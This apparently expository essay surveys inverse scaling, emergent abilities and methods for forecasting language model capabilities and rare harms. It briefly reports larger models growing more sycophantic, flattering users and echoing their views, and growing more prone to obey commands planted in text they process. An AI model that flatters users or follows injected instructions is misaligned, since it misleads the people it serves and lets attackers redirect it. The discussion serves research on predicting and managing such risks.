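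They suggest four causes. The first is a strong prior, where the model relies on memorized text instead of the prompt. For example, when a prompt asks for a quote that ends in "heavy" and begins "Absence makes the heart grow", larger models more often choose "fonder". The second is unwanted imitation of human mistakes, such as common errors in logic. The third is that some tasks contain an easier distractor task. When asked what a beagle is *not*, a model that overlooks the negation confidently picks "dog". The fourth is that the examples in a prompt may be correct but misleading.

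Hindsight neglect is a case of misleading examples. The prompt describes ten bets and labels each one as a right or wrong decision. A bet is right if its expected value (the average result over many repetitions) is positive. In all ten examples, people won the good bets and lost the bad ones. The final question breaks this pattern. David has a 94% chance of losing \$50 and a 6% chance of winning \$5, so the expected value is

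$$0.94 \times (-50) + 0.06 \times 5 = -46.70 \text{ dollars}.$$

In one task, models judge whether taking a bet was the right decision. In one example, David wins a bet that he was still wrong to take. Small models did about as well as chance. Starting at around $10^{22}$ FLOP, larger models did worse than chance, apparently because they had learned the simpler rule that winning means the decision was right. But GPT-4 then scored 100%.

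Such recoveries turned out to be fairly common. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, ran the 11 prize tasks on Google's PaLM models, the largest of which was trained with about five times as much compute as any model in the contest. Six tasks showed U-shaped scaling, in which performance falls and then rises as models get larger. Performance improved throughout on one task and still got worse on the other four. Wei and colleagues suggest that medium-sized models learn the distractor task first and that large ones learn to ignore it, but they didn't test this explanation.

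Anwar and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the trend had reversed for "almost all" of the tasks, but it had reversed for only six or seven of the 11. The phrase fits better with a second experiment, in which Wei and colleagues added one solved example to each prompt and none of the 11 tasks still showed inverse scaling. The recovery was also weak on four of the six U-shaped tasks, where, as McKenzie and colleagues point out, the largest PaLM model still scored below the smallest. It was strong on the other two, hindsight neglect and a task about rounding numbers.

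GPT-4 did well on several other prize tasks but scored below chance on the one with altered quotations, where it did worse than every GPT-3 model. Performance can also improve with scale and then decline. In the contest's prompt injection task, a model had to copy or capitalize sentences without obeying any commands inside them. Models improved until about $10^{21}$ FLOP as they learned to copy, then got worse as they began to follow the commands.

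Inverse scaling can also mean that an unwanted behavior becomes more common as models grow. In 2022, Perez and colleagues found that larger models were more sycophantic, meaning they tended more to tell users what they want to hear. For example, they were more likely to repeat a user's political views. Anwar and colleagues saw this as a sign that training on human ratings rewards the wrong thing.

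Later evidence suggests that sycophancy depends more on training than on size. In 2023 the blogger nostalgebraist tested OpenAI models that had not been trained on human ratings and found no sycophancy at any size, so the 2022 trend doesn't hold for every family of models. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model excessively flattering, and partly blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

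### Newer cases, and longer reasoning

Two studies from 2026 looked for inverse scaling on ordinary benchmarks instead of specially designed tasks. One, Hakim's *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (April 2026), tested 31 models on 1,485 problems. On 115 of these, models with up to 10 billion parameters averaged 66.1% correct, while models with at least 70 billion averaged 41.5%.

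Hakim selected the 115 problems because they showed that gap, so it is weak evidence about the effect of size. Even if size made no difference, the small models would do better on some problems by chance. The large models did better on 715 other problems.

In the second, more informative part of the study, Hakim asked seven of the models for short answers to the same problems. Accuracy rose by 26 percentage points for the large models and fell by 3 for the small ones. On two of the five benchmarks, the large models overtook the small ones. This suggests that the large models were able to solve the problems but had lost points by elaborating too much. Part of their gain may still come from how he selected the problems, since he chose ones on which large models had done badly, and any change of prompt might have helped. Repeating the comparison on randomly chosen problems would settle this.

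*On the Limits of Scale* (Saxena, Suglia and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 models from four families on narrow categories of questions about images. In 375 of 10,434 comparisons (3.6%), a smaller model answered at least five more questions correctly than a larger one from the same family. On a test of fitting missing pieces into pictures, for example, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters beat one with 32 billion by 22 percentage points.

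Chance probably explains many of the 375 cases. Only about a third would pass a standard significance test, even before correcting for the thousands of comparisons. Better evidence comes from 13 categories in which the pattern appeared in at least three of the four families. But models in one family can differ in their training data and image-processing components as well as in size, so Saxena and colleagues can't attribute the losses to size alone. Most of the affected curves also went up and down instead of falling steadily.

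Since 2024, developers have also improved models by letting them write out longer reasoning before they answer. This uses more compute when the model runs rather than during training, and it can also make answers less accurate. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) gave models trivial counting questions with distracting material in the middle. A prompt might mention an apple and an orange, add some irrelevant probabilities, and then ask how many fruits there are. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 was right almost every time with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% with longer reasoning.

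In another test, Gema and colleagues let the models choose how long to reason, sampled five answers to each question and compared the shortest with the longest. With five distractors, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30% as the answers got longer. This is weaker evidence that longer reasoning causes errors, because a model may write more once its reasoning has gone wrong. The Claude experiment avoids much of this problem because the researchers set the reasoning budget.

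The effect depended on the model and the task. When the distracting material was computer code, OpenAI's o3 became more accurate when it was allowed to reason for longer. Accuracy on standard arithmetic tests stayed high however long the models reasoned, and it fell little on the old prize tasks. Longer reasoning thus has its own weaknesses, which a test designed to detect the failures of larger models may miss.

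### The scale ceiling

A falling curve doesn't prove that an ability is out of reach, as GPT-4's perfect score on hindsight neglect shows. An ability lies above the scale ceiling only if scale alone can't produce it in a model of any size. Proving this takes an argument that covers models of every size, but a single model that succeeds through scale alone would disprove it. The agenda's candidates for abilities above the ceiling include abstract reasoning, understanding cause and effect, avoiding invented facts, and resisting manipulation.

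Reasoning has advanced the most. Anwar and colleagues considered it unclear how much scaling alone could improve it, and by 2026 models were producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Scaling up pretraining doesn't explain all of this progress, since o3 outperformed GPT-4o because of reinforcement learning. It is still unknown whether pretraining alone would eventually have produced the same ability, and developers now have little reason to find out.

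A similar change has weakened the argument about cause and effect. Kirk and Krueger (2022) argued that a model trained only on a fixed dataset may be unable to avoid mistaking correlations for causes. It can learn from the data that wet streets and umbrellas go together, but it can't wet a street to test whether that makes umbrellas appear. Lampinen and colleagues (2023) replied that text is full of descriptions of experiments and their results, from which a model could learn how to investigate causes. Models trained with reinforcement learning also act and observe the results, at least within their training tasks, so Kirk and Krueger's premise no longer fully applies to them.

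The arguments about hallucinations, or invented facts, still hold but prove less than they may seem to. Kalai and Vempala showed in 2023 that a model with well-calibrated probabilities must invent certain kinds of facts at a rate close to the share of such facts that appear only once in its training data (for example, a birthday mentioned on one web page). This applies to a model straight after pretraining, and a developer can then train it to admit when it doesn't know. Xu and colleagues proved in 2024 that every language model must answer some questions falsely, but their proof doesn't show how often this happens on questions people ask.

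We have the least reason to expect resistance to manipulation to improve with size. McKenzie and colleagues expected models to keep becoming more vulnerable to prompt injection as they grow, because a language model receives its instructions and the text it is working on as one stream of tokens. A model that is better at following instructions will also be better at following those planted in the text. They proposed marking instructions and text differently during training so that the model can learn which to obey.

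## What unexpected capabilities mean for safety, and how much warning is possible

Anwar et al.'s central worry, that a model's abilities are unpredictable even though its loss is predictable, follows an argument in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022).

Ganguli and colleagues, who worked at Anthropic, began by explaining why developers keep scaling. A scaling law lets a company calculate the cost of reaching a given loss. Lower loss is associated with better average performance across many tasks, so the company can expect a return on its money without knowing which products will succeed. Scientific curiosity and prestige also motivate developers. About a year after OpenAI announced GPT-3, organizations around the world announced many models of similar size in quick succession.

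No such calculation predicts how well a model will do a single task. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to weather, where a seasonal average is easier to predict than the weather on a particular day. Because overall performance is easier to predict, developers have a strong reason to build the next model before they know what it will be able to do. By the time anyone can measure a harmful ability, the model already exists and may have users.

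This can go wrong in two ways. Sometimes an ability people are watching for arrives sooner than they expected. GPT-3's accuracy on three-digit addition, for example, went from 8% with 13 billion parameters to 80% with 175 billion. Anyone following that test would have known what to look for but misjudged when it would come.

In other cases, a capability goes unnoticed because nobody tests for it. To show this, Ganguli and colleagues asked language models to predict which criminal defendants would reoffend, a task they think no language model should do. They used records of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and compared the models with COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk. Accuracy rose with model size, and the largest model, with 52 billion parameters, reached 63%, close to COMPAS's 66%. It was also biased against Black defendants. When the prompt mentioned race, the model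 wrongly predicted reoffending 2.21 times as often for Black defendants as for white ones, compared with 1.92 times for COMPAS.

The racial disparity grew smoothly with model size, starting at about 12 billion parameters. It was unexpected only because nobody had had a reason to test for it. A better forecasting formula might have helped predict performance on addition, but it could not have predicted the disparity because there were no earlier scores to extrapolate.

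### The case for worrying less

In spring 2023, more than 1,000 people signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in giant AI experiments, partly because of unpredictable emergent abilities. Rylan Schaeffer, lead author of the 2023 paper on scoring, thought this particular worry could perhaps be considered resolved. In Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), he said of artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's) that "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming."

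If an ability grows smoothly under some metric, people who track that metric will get warning. But they have to choose the right metric beforehand, as Anwar and colleagues objected, and they also have to know what level of it is dangerous. Suppose that breaking into a computer network takes ten steps, all of which must work, and that a model succeeds at each one independently with the same probability. If safety staff consider a 1% chance of a complete break-in unacceptable, they should raise the alarm when the model's success rate per step reaches 63%. If the break-in takes only five steps, they should raise it at 40%. Staff who measure the success rate perfectly but miscount the steps will raise the alarm too early or too late.

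Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) point out in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* that the all-or-nothing metric is the one that matters for many policy decisions. Like Du and colleagues, they found emergence under a continuous metric, in their case on MMLU and CommonsenseQA, so switching to a continuous metric does not guarantee early warning.

Schaeffer's argument also doesn't cover abilities that nobody tests for. For example, the bias in predicting reoffending grew smoothly, but this gave no one any warning. For abilities that people do test for, the amount of warning depends on how far ahead the available methods can forecast.

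### How far should a forecast reach?

Anwar and colleagues suggest that a scaling law for a task should extrapolate accurately over at least a hundredfold increase in the resource. They borrowed this standard from Stumpf and Porter (2012), who proposed it for power laws in science generally. The task formulas that Anwar and colleagues discussed had been shown to extrapolate accurately only to twice the largest value used to fit them.

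The warning time a forecast gives depends on how fast developers scale. If training compute grows fourfold each year, a forecast that reaches a hundredfold increase in compute gives a little over three years of warning, while one that reaches only a fourfold increase gives one year. A year may be enough to decide whether to train the next model, but not to write a law or prepare a hospital system for new biological threats.

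Developers have been able to forecast a large model's loss for years. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI fitted a scaling law to models trained with up to 10,000 times less compute than GPT-4. Shortly after the GPT-4 run began, and without using any of its partial results, OpenAI accurately predicted the model's final loss on OpenAI's internal codebase.

OpenAI also forecast some of GPT-4's abilities. According to Snell and colleagues, those forecasts extended to 1,000 times the scale of the smaller models, but only for tasks on which those models already scored above chance. When every existing model scores at chance, there is no trend to extend, and scores would look the same before a dangerous ability suddenly appeared in the next model.

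### Getting a signal from models that fail

One solution is to make the ability appear early. Snell and colleagues do this by fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on examples of a task. Models that fail with only a few examples in the prompt may succeed after fine-tuning, and more fine-tuning data lets weaker models succeed.

They fine-tuned saved stages of a 3-billion-parameter model on different amounts of data. For each number of examples $D$, they estimated the pretraining loss $E$ at which scores begin to rise above chance. They then fitted

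$$E(D) = k(\log D)^{\alpha} + c,$$

where $k$, $\alpha$ and $c$ are constants for the task, and extended the curve down to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt. The result is a forecast of the loss at which a future model will begin to do the task without fine-tuning, along with a range of uncertainty. It doesn't tell a developer how good the model will then become.

Larger models from the same series confirmed the forecasts, but the forecasts extended to only 4.3 times the compute on MMLU, 3.9 times on GSM8K, 2.3 times on CoLA (a test of grammar) and 1.9 times on CommonsenseQA.

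The researchers counted a forecast as successful if it came within 0.1 of the true loss, a generous margin. When they applied the method to Meta's LLaMA 2 models and a set of hard programming problems, they treated a 0.15 drop in loss as equivalent to growing the model from 70 billion to about 325 billion parameters. By that conversion, an error of 0.1 is equivalent to more than doubling the model's size.

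Fine-tuned scores are useful even without the extrapolation. If anyone can download a model's parameters, a malicious user can fine-tune it too, so an ability that appears only after fine-tuning is already a risk.

Another solution is to make the test easier. In *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026), models receive part of a worked solution, or a stronger "teacher" model that can see the solution influences their choice of each token. Scores rise with the amount of help much as they do with training compute, so the researchers fitted both with one formula:

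$$\text{score} = \max\bigl(F,\; B + (A - B)\,\sigma(\beta_1 \log_{10} C + \beta_2 H + \beta_3)\bigr).$$

Here $H$ is the amount of help and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. $F$ is a floor for models that can't do the task, $A$ and $B$ are the upper and lower limits of the curve, and the $\beta$s are fitted constants. The formula adds the compute and help terms inside $\sigma$, so help of size $H$ has the same effect as multiplying compute by $10^{\beta_2 H/\beta_1}$. Small models with help therefore trace the curve that larger models should follow without it. Setting $H$ to zero gives the forecast for the original test.

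Van Adrichem and colleagues used models trained with at most $10^{20}$ FLOP to predict the GSM8K score of a model trained with $10^{23}$ FLOP. Their prediction was within 3 percentage points of the true score of 25.9%, while an ordinary scaling law fitted to the same small models gave a prediction 13 points too low. The small models scored near zero, and the extrapolation covered a thousandfold increase in compute, well beyond the hundredfold standard.

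It is still only one test of school mathematics. The large model already existed, so the researchers were not predicting an unknown result. They also needed several training runs at most model sizes. With a single run per size, their average forecast error rose from 3.3 points to 10.2.

The need for worked solutions is a bigger obstacle for safety. To forecast whether a model could plan a cyberattack, someone would first have to write out successful attacks in detail. No one can write out solutions to problems that haven't been solved. Van Adrichem and colleagues did not try the method on safety tests, though they recommend doing so.

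A developer can also forecast a model's scores after training has begun. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on public records of other models' training. The network predicts a new model's scores for the rest of a run from its scores in the first 20% and the probabilities it assigns to a sample of text. The average error on 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped curve. The forecast extends only to five times the training already done, and the developer is already paying for the run by then, but can still stop it.

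### Trends across public models

Few outsiders can afford to train a series of models for forecasting, but they can compare the many that companies have released. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, collected the scores of 77 models on standard benchmarks. Three numbers per model captured about 97% of the variation. Calling these three numbers $S$, they proposed that

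$$S \approx \theta_f \log C + \nu_f, \qquad \text{score on a harder task} \approx \sigma(\beta^{\top} S + \alpha).$$

The constants $\theta_f$ and $\nu_f$ differ between model families, because some developers get more ability out of the same compute. The constants $\beta$ and $\alpha$ depend only on the task, so researchers can estimate them using models from every family.

Ruan and colleagues fitted their curves to models trained with at most $8.4 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP and published their predictions in May 2024. Four months later they checked the predictions against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained with several hundred times that much compute. The predictions held up on tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent. Because Ruan and colleagues published the predictions in advance, this is stronger evidence than a fit to known results.

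However, the predictions used each new model's own scores on the standard benchmarks, which are available only after training. Forecasts based on training compute alone were much worse. The method therefore uses easily run tests to predict the results of more demanding ones. It could help a developer decide which dangerous abilities to investigate before release, but not whether to train the model.

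In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimate the score that only the top 2% of models with a given amount of pretraining compute exceed, after developers have trained them further to follow instructions or solve problems. For models pretrained with $10^{24}$ FLOP, the estimated score is 54% on the hardest problems in a mathematics benchmark.

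They tested each curve on models released in the following three months, and only within the range of compute they had already seen. On four of six benchmarks, the share of new models below the curve was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. In mathematics, the curve kept moving up as training methods improved. A good match over three months is useful for budgeting, but it is not evidence that the curves hold for models trained with more compute than the range tested.

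### Rare harm in a widely used model

A model can also surprise its developer after release because many people use it. Suppose each reply has a one-in-a-million chance of giving dangerous instructions. A test with 1,000 questions will almost certainly miss this, but over a million replies there is a 63% chance that it happens at least once.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate this risk from small tests. Their method starts with the probability $p$ that a given query produces a harmful answer, which they measure by sampling many answers or by reading the model's token probabilities. They then look at the ten most dangerous queries in the test. If $p_n$ is the level that one query in $n$ reaches, they fit the straight line

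$$-\log(-\log p_n) = u + v \log n$$

and extend it to larger $n$. The double logarithm also appears in the 2024 method for measuring very low success rates, but there the line ran against the number of parameters, while here it runs against the number of queries.

Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the most dangerous of 90,000, and came within a factor of ten of the true probability in 86% of their tests on chemical and biological misuse. Elsewhere they extended forecasts by up to three orders of magnitude. Their main misuse forecasts were too low 34% of the time, and a low forecast can give a developer false confidence. The method also assumes that users will ask the same kinds of questions as the testers, but a determined attacker will keep changing them. It applies to one finished model, so it doesn't show what a larger one would do.

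| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Longest reach tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss curve | Loss of smaller models | Loss of a larger model | Up to 10,000 times the compute |
| Fine-tuning | Scores of weak models after extra training | Loss at which an ability appears | 4.3 times the compute |
| Hints | Scores of weak models with help | Score of a larger model without help | 1,000 times the compute |
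| Early part of a run | Scores and token probabilities so far | Scores later in the run | 5 times the compute |
| Shared skill measures | A finished model's scores on cheap tests | Its scores on harder tests | Several hundred times the compute |
| Best public scores | Pretraining compute | Score that the best models reach | Three months, with no extra compute |
| Rare outputs | Harm probabilities for a few hundred queries | Risk from many more queries | About 1,000 times the queries |

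Hinting is the only method that has met the hundredfold standard, without using anything from the larger model, for an ability that small models appear to lack. All of these methods need a test for the ability or harmful output being forecast. Without one, none of them would have revealed that language models could predict reoffending. Searching small models for untested abilities has limited value because many of the most surprising ones appear only in large models, as Ganguli and colleagues point out. Developers therefore have to look for untested abilities in each new model, before release and as people begin to use it.

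### Decisions that already depend on forecasts

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for progress accelerated by AI. In November 2026, the company said in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met this threshold. It based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

Acting on a forecast is sensible when waiting for proof would leave too little time to prepare. If the forecast overestimates the model's capabilities, the company takes precautions early, which costs money but doesn't reduce safety. But a company allowed to rely on its own forecasts could also forecast that a threshold is still far away. Outsiders can check a test score by repeating the test, but they need the company's data and reasoning to check a forecast.

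Forecasts based on simple trends can also be too low. In the same month, the research group Epoch AI reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored above the earlier trend on Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks. Precautions timed to the old trend would have come late for this model, though one high score doesn't prove that the trend has changed. A combined score also doesn't show which abilities arrived earlier than expected.

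Laws are based on a cruder forecast, that models trained with more compute will be more dangerous. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, objects that lawmakers who rely on such a rule overestimate how well anyone can predict which abilities emerge at which scale. She points out that lawmakers never justified choosing $10^{25}$ over any other number.

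Hooker also gives examples of small models that beat much larger ones, such as Aya 23, which has 8 billion parameters and easily outperforms the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM. Training compute also excludes the compute a model uses when it runs, which can greatly increase what it can do. Zhang and colleagues' results support her on mathematics, where the best score at a given amount of compute kept rising, so a fixed threshold would exempt increasingly capable models. Their other benchmarks support her less, since on four of the six the relationship between compute and the best scores stayed fairly stable.

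Hooker proposes a threshold that moves each year with the models developers release, combined with several measures of performance. A threshold set at a percentile would flag the same share of models even if all of them became dangerous, and performance can be measured only once a model exists. Developers can calculate training compute before they start, so it is useful for deciding which models need closer testing, but it is a poor reason to assume that a model below the threshold is safe.
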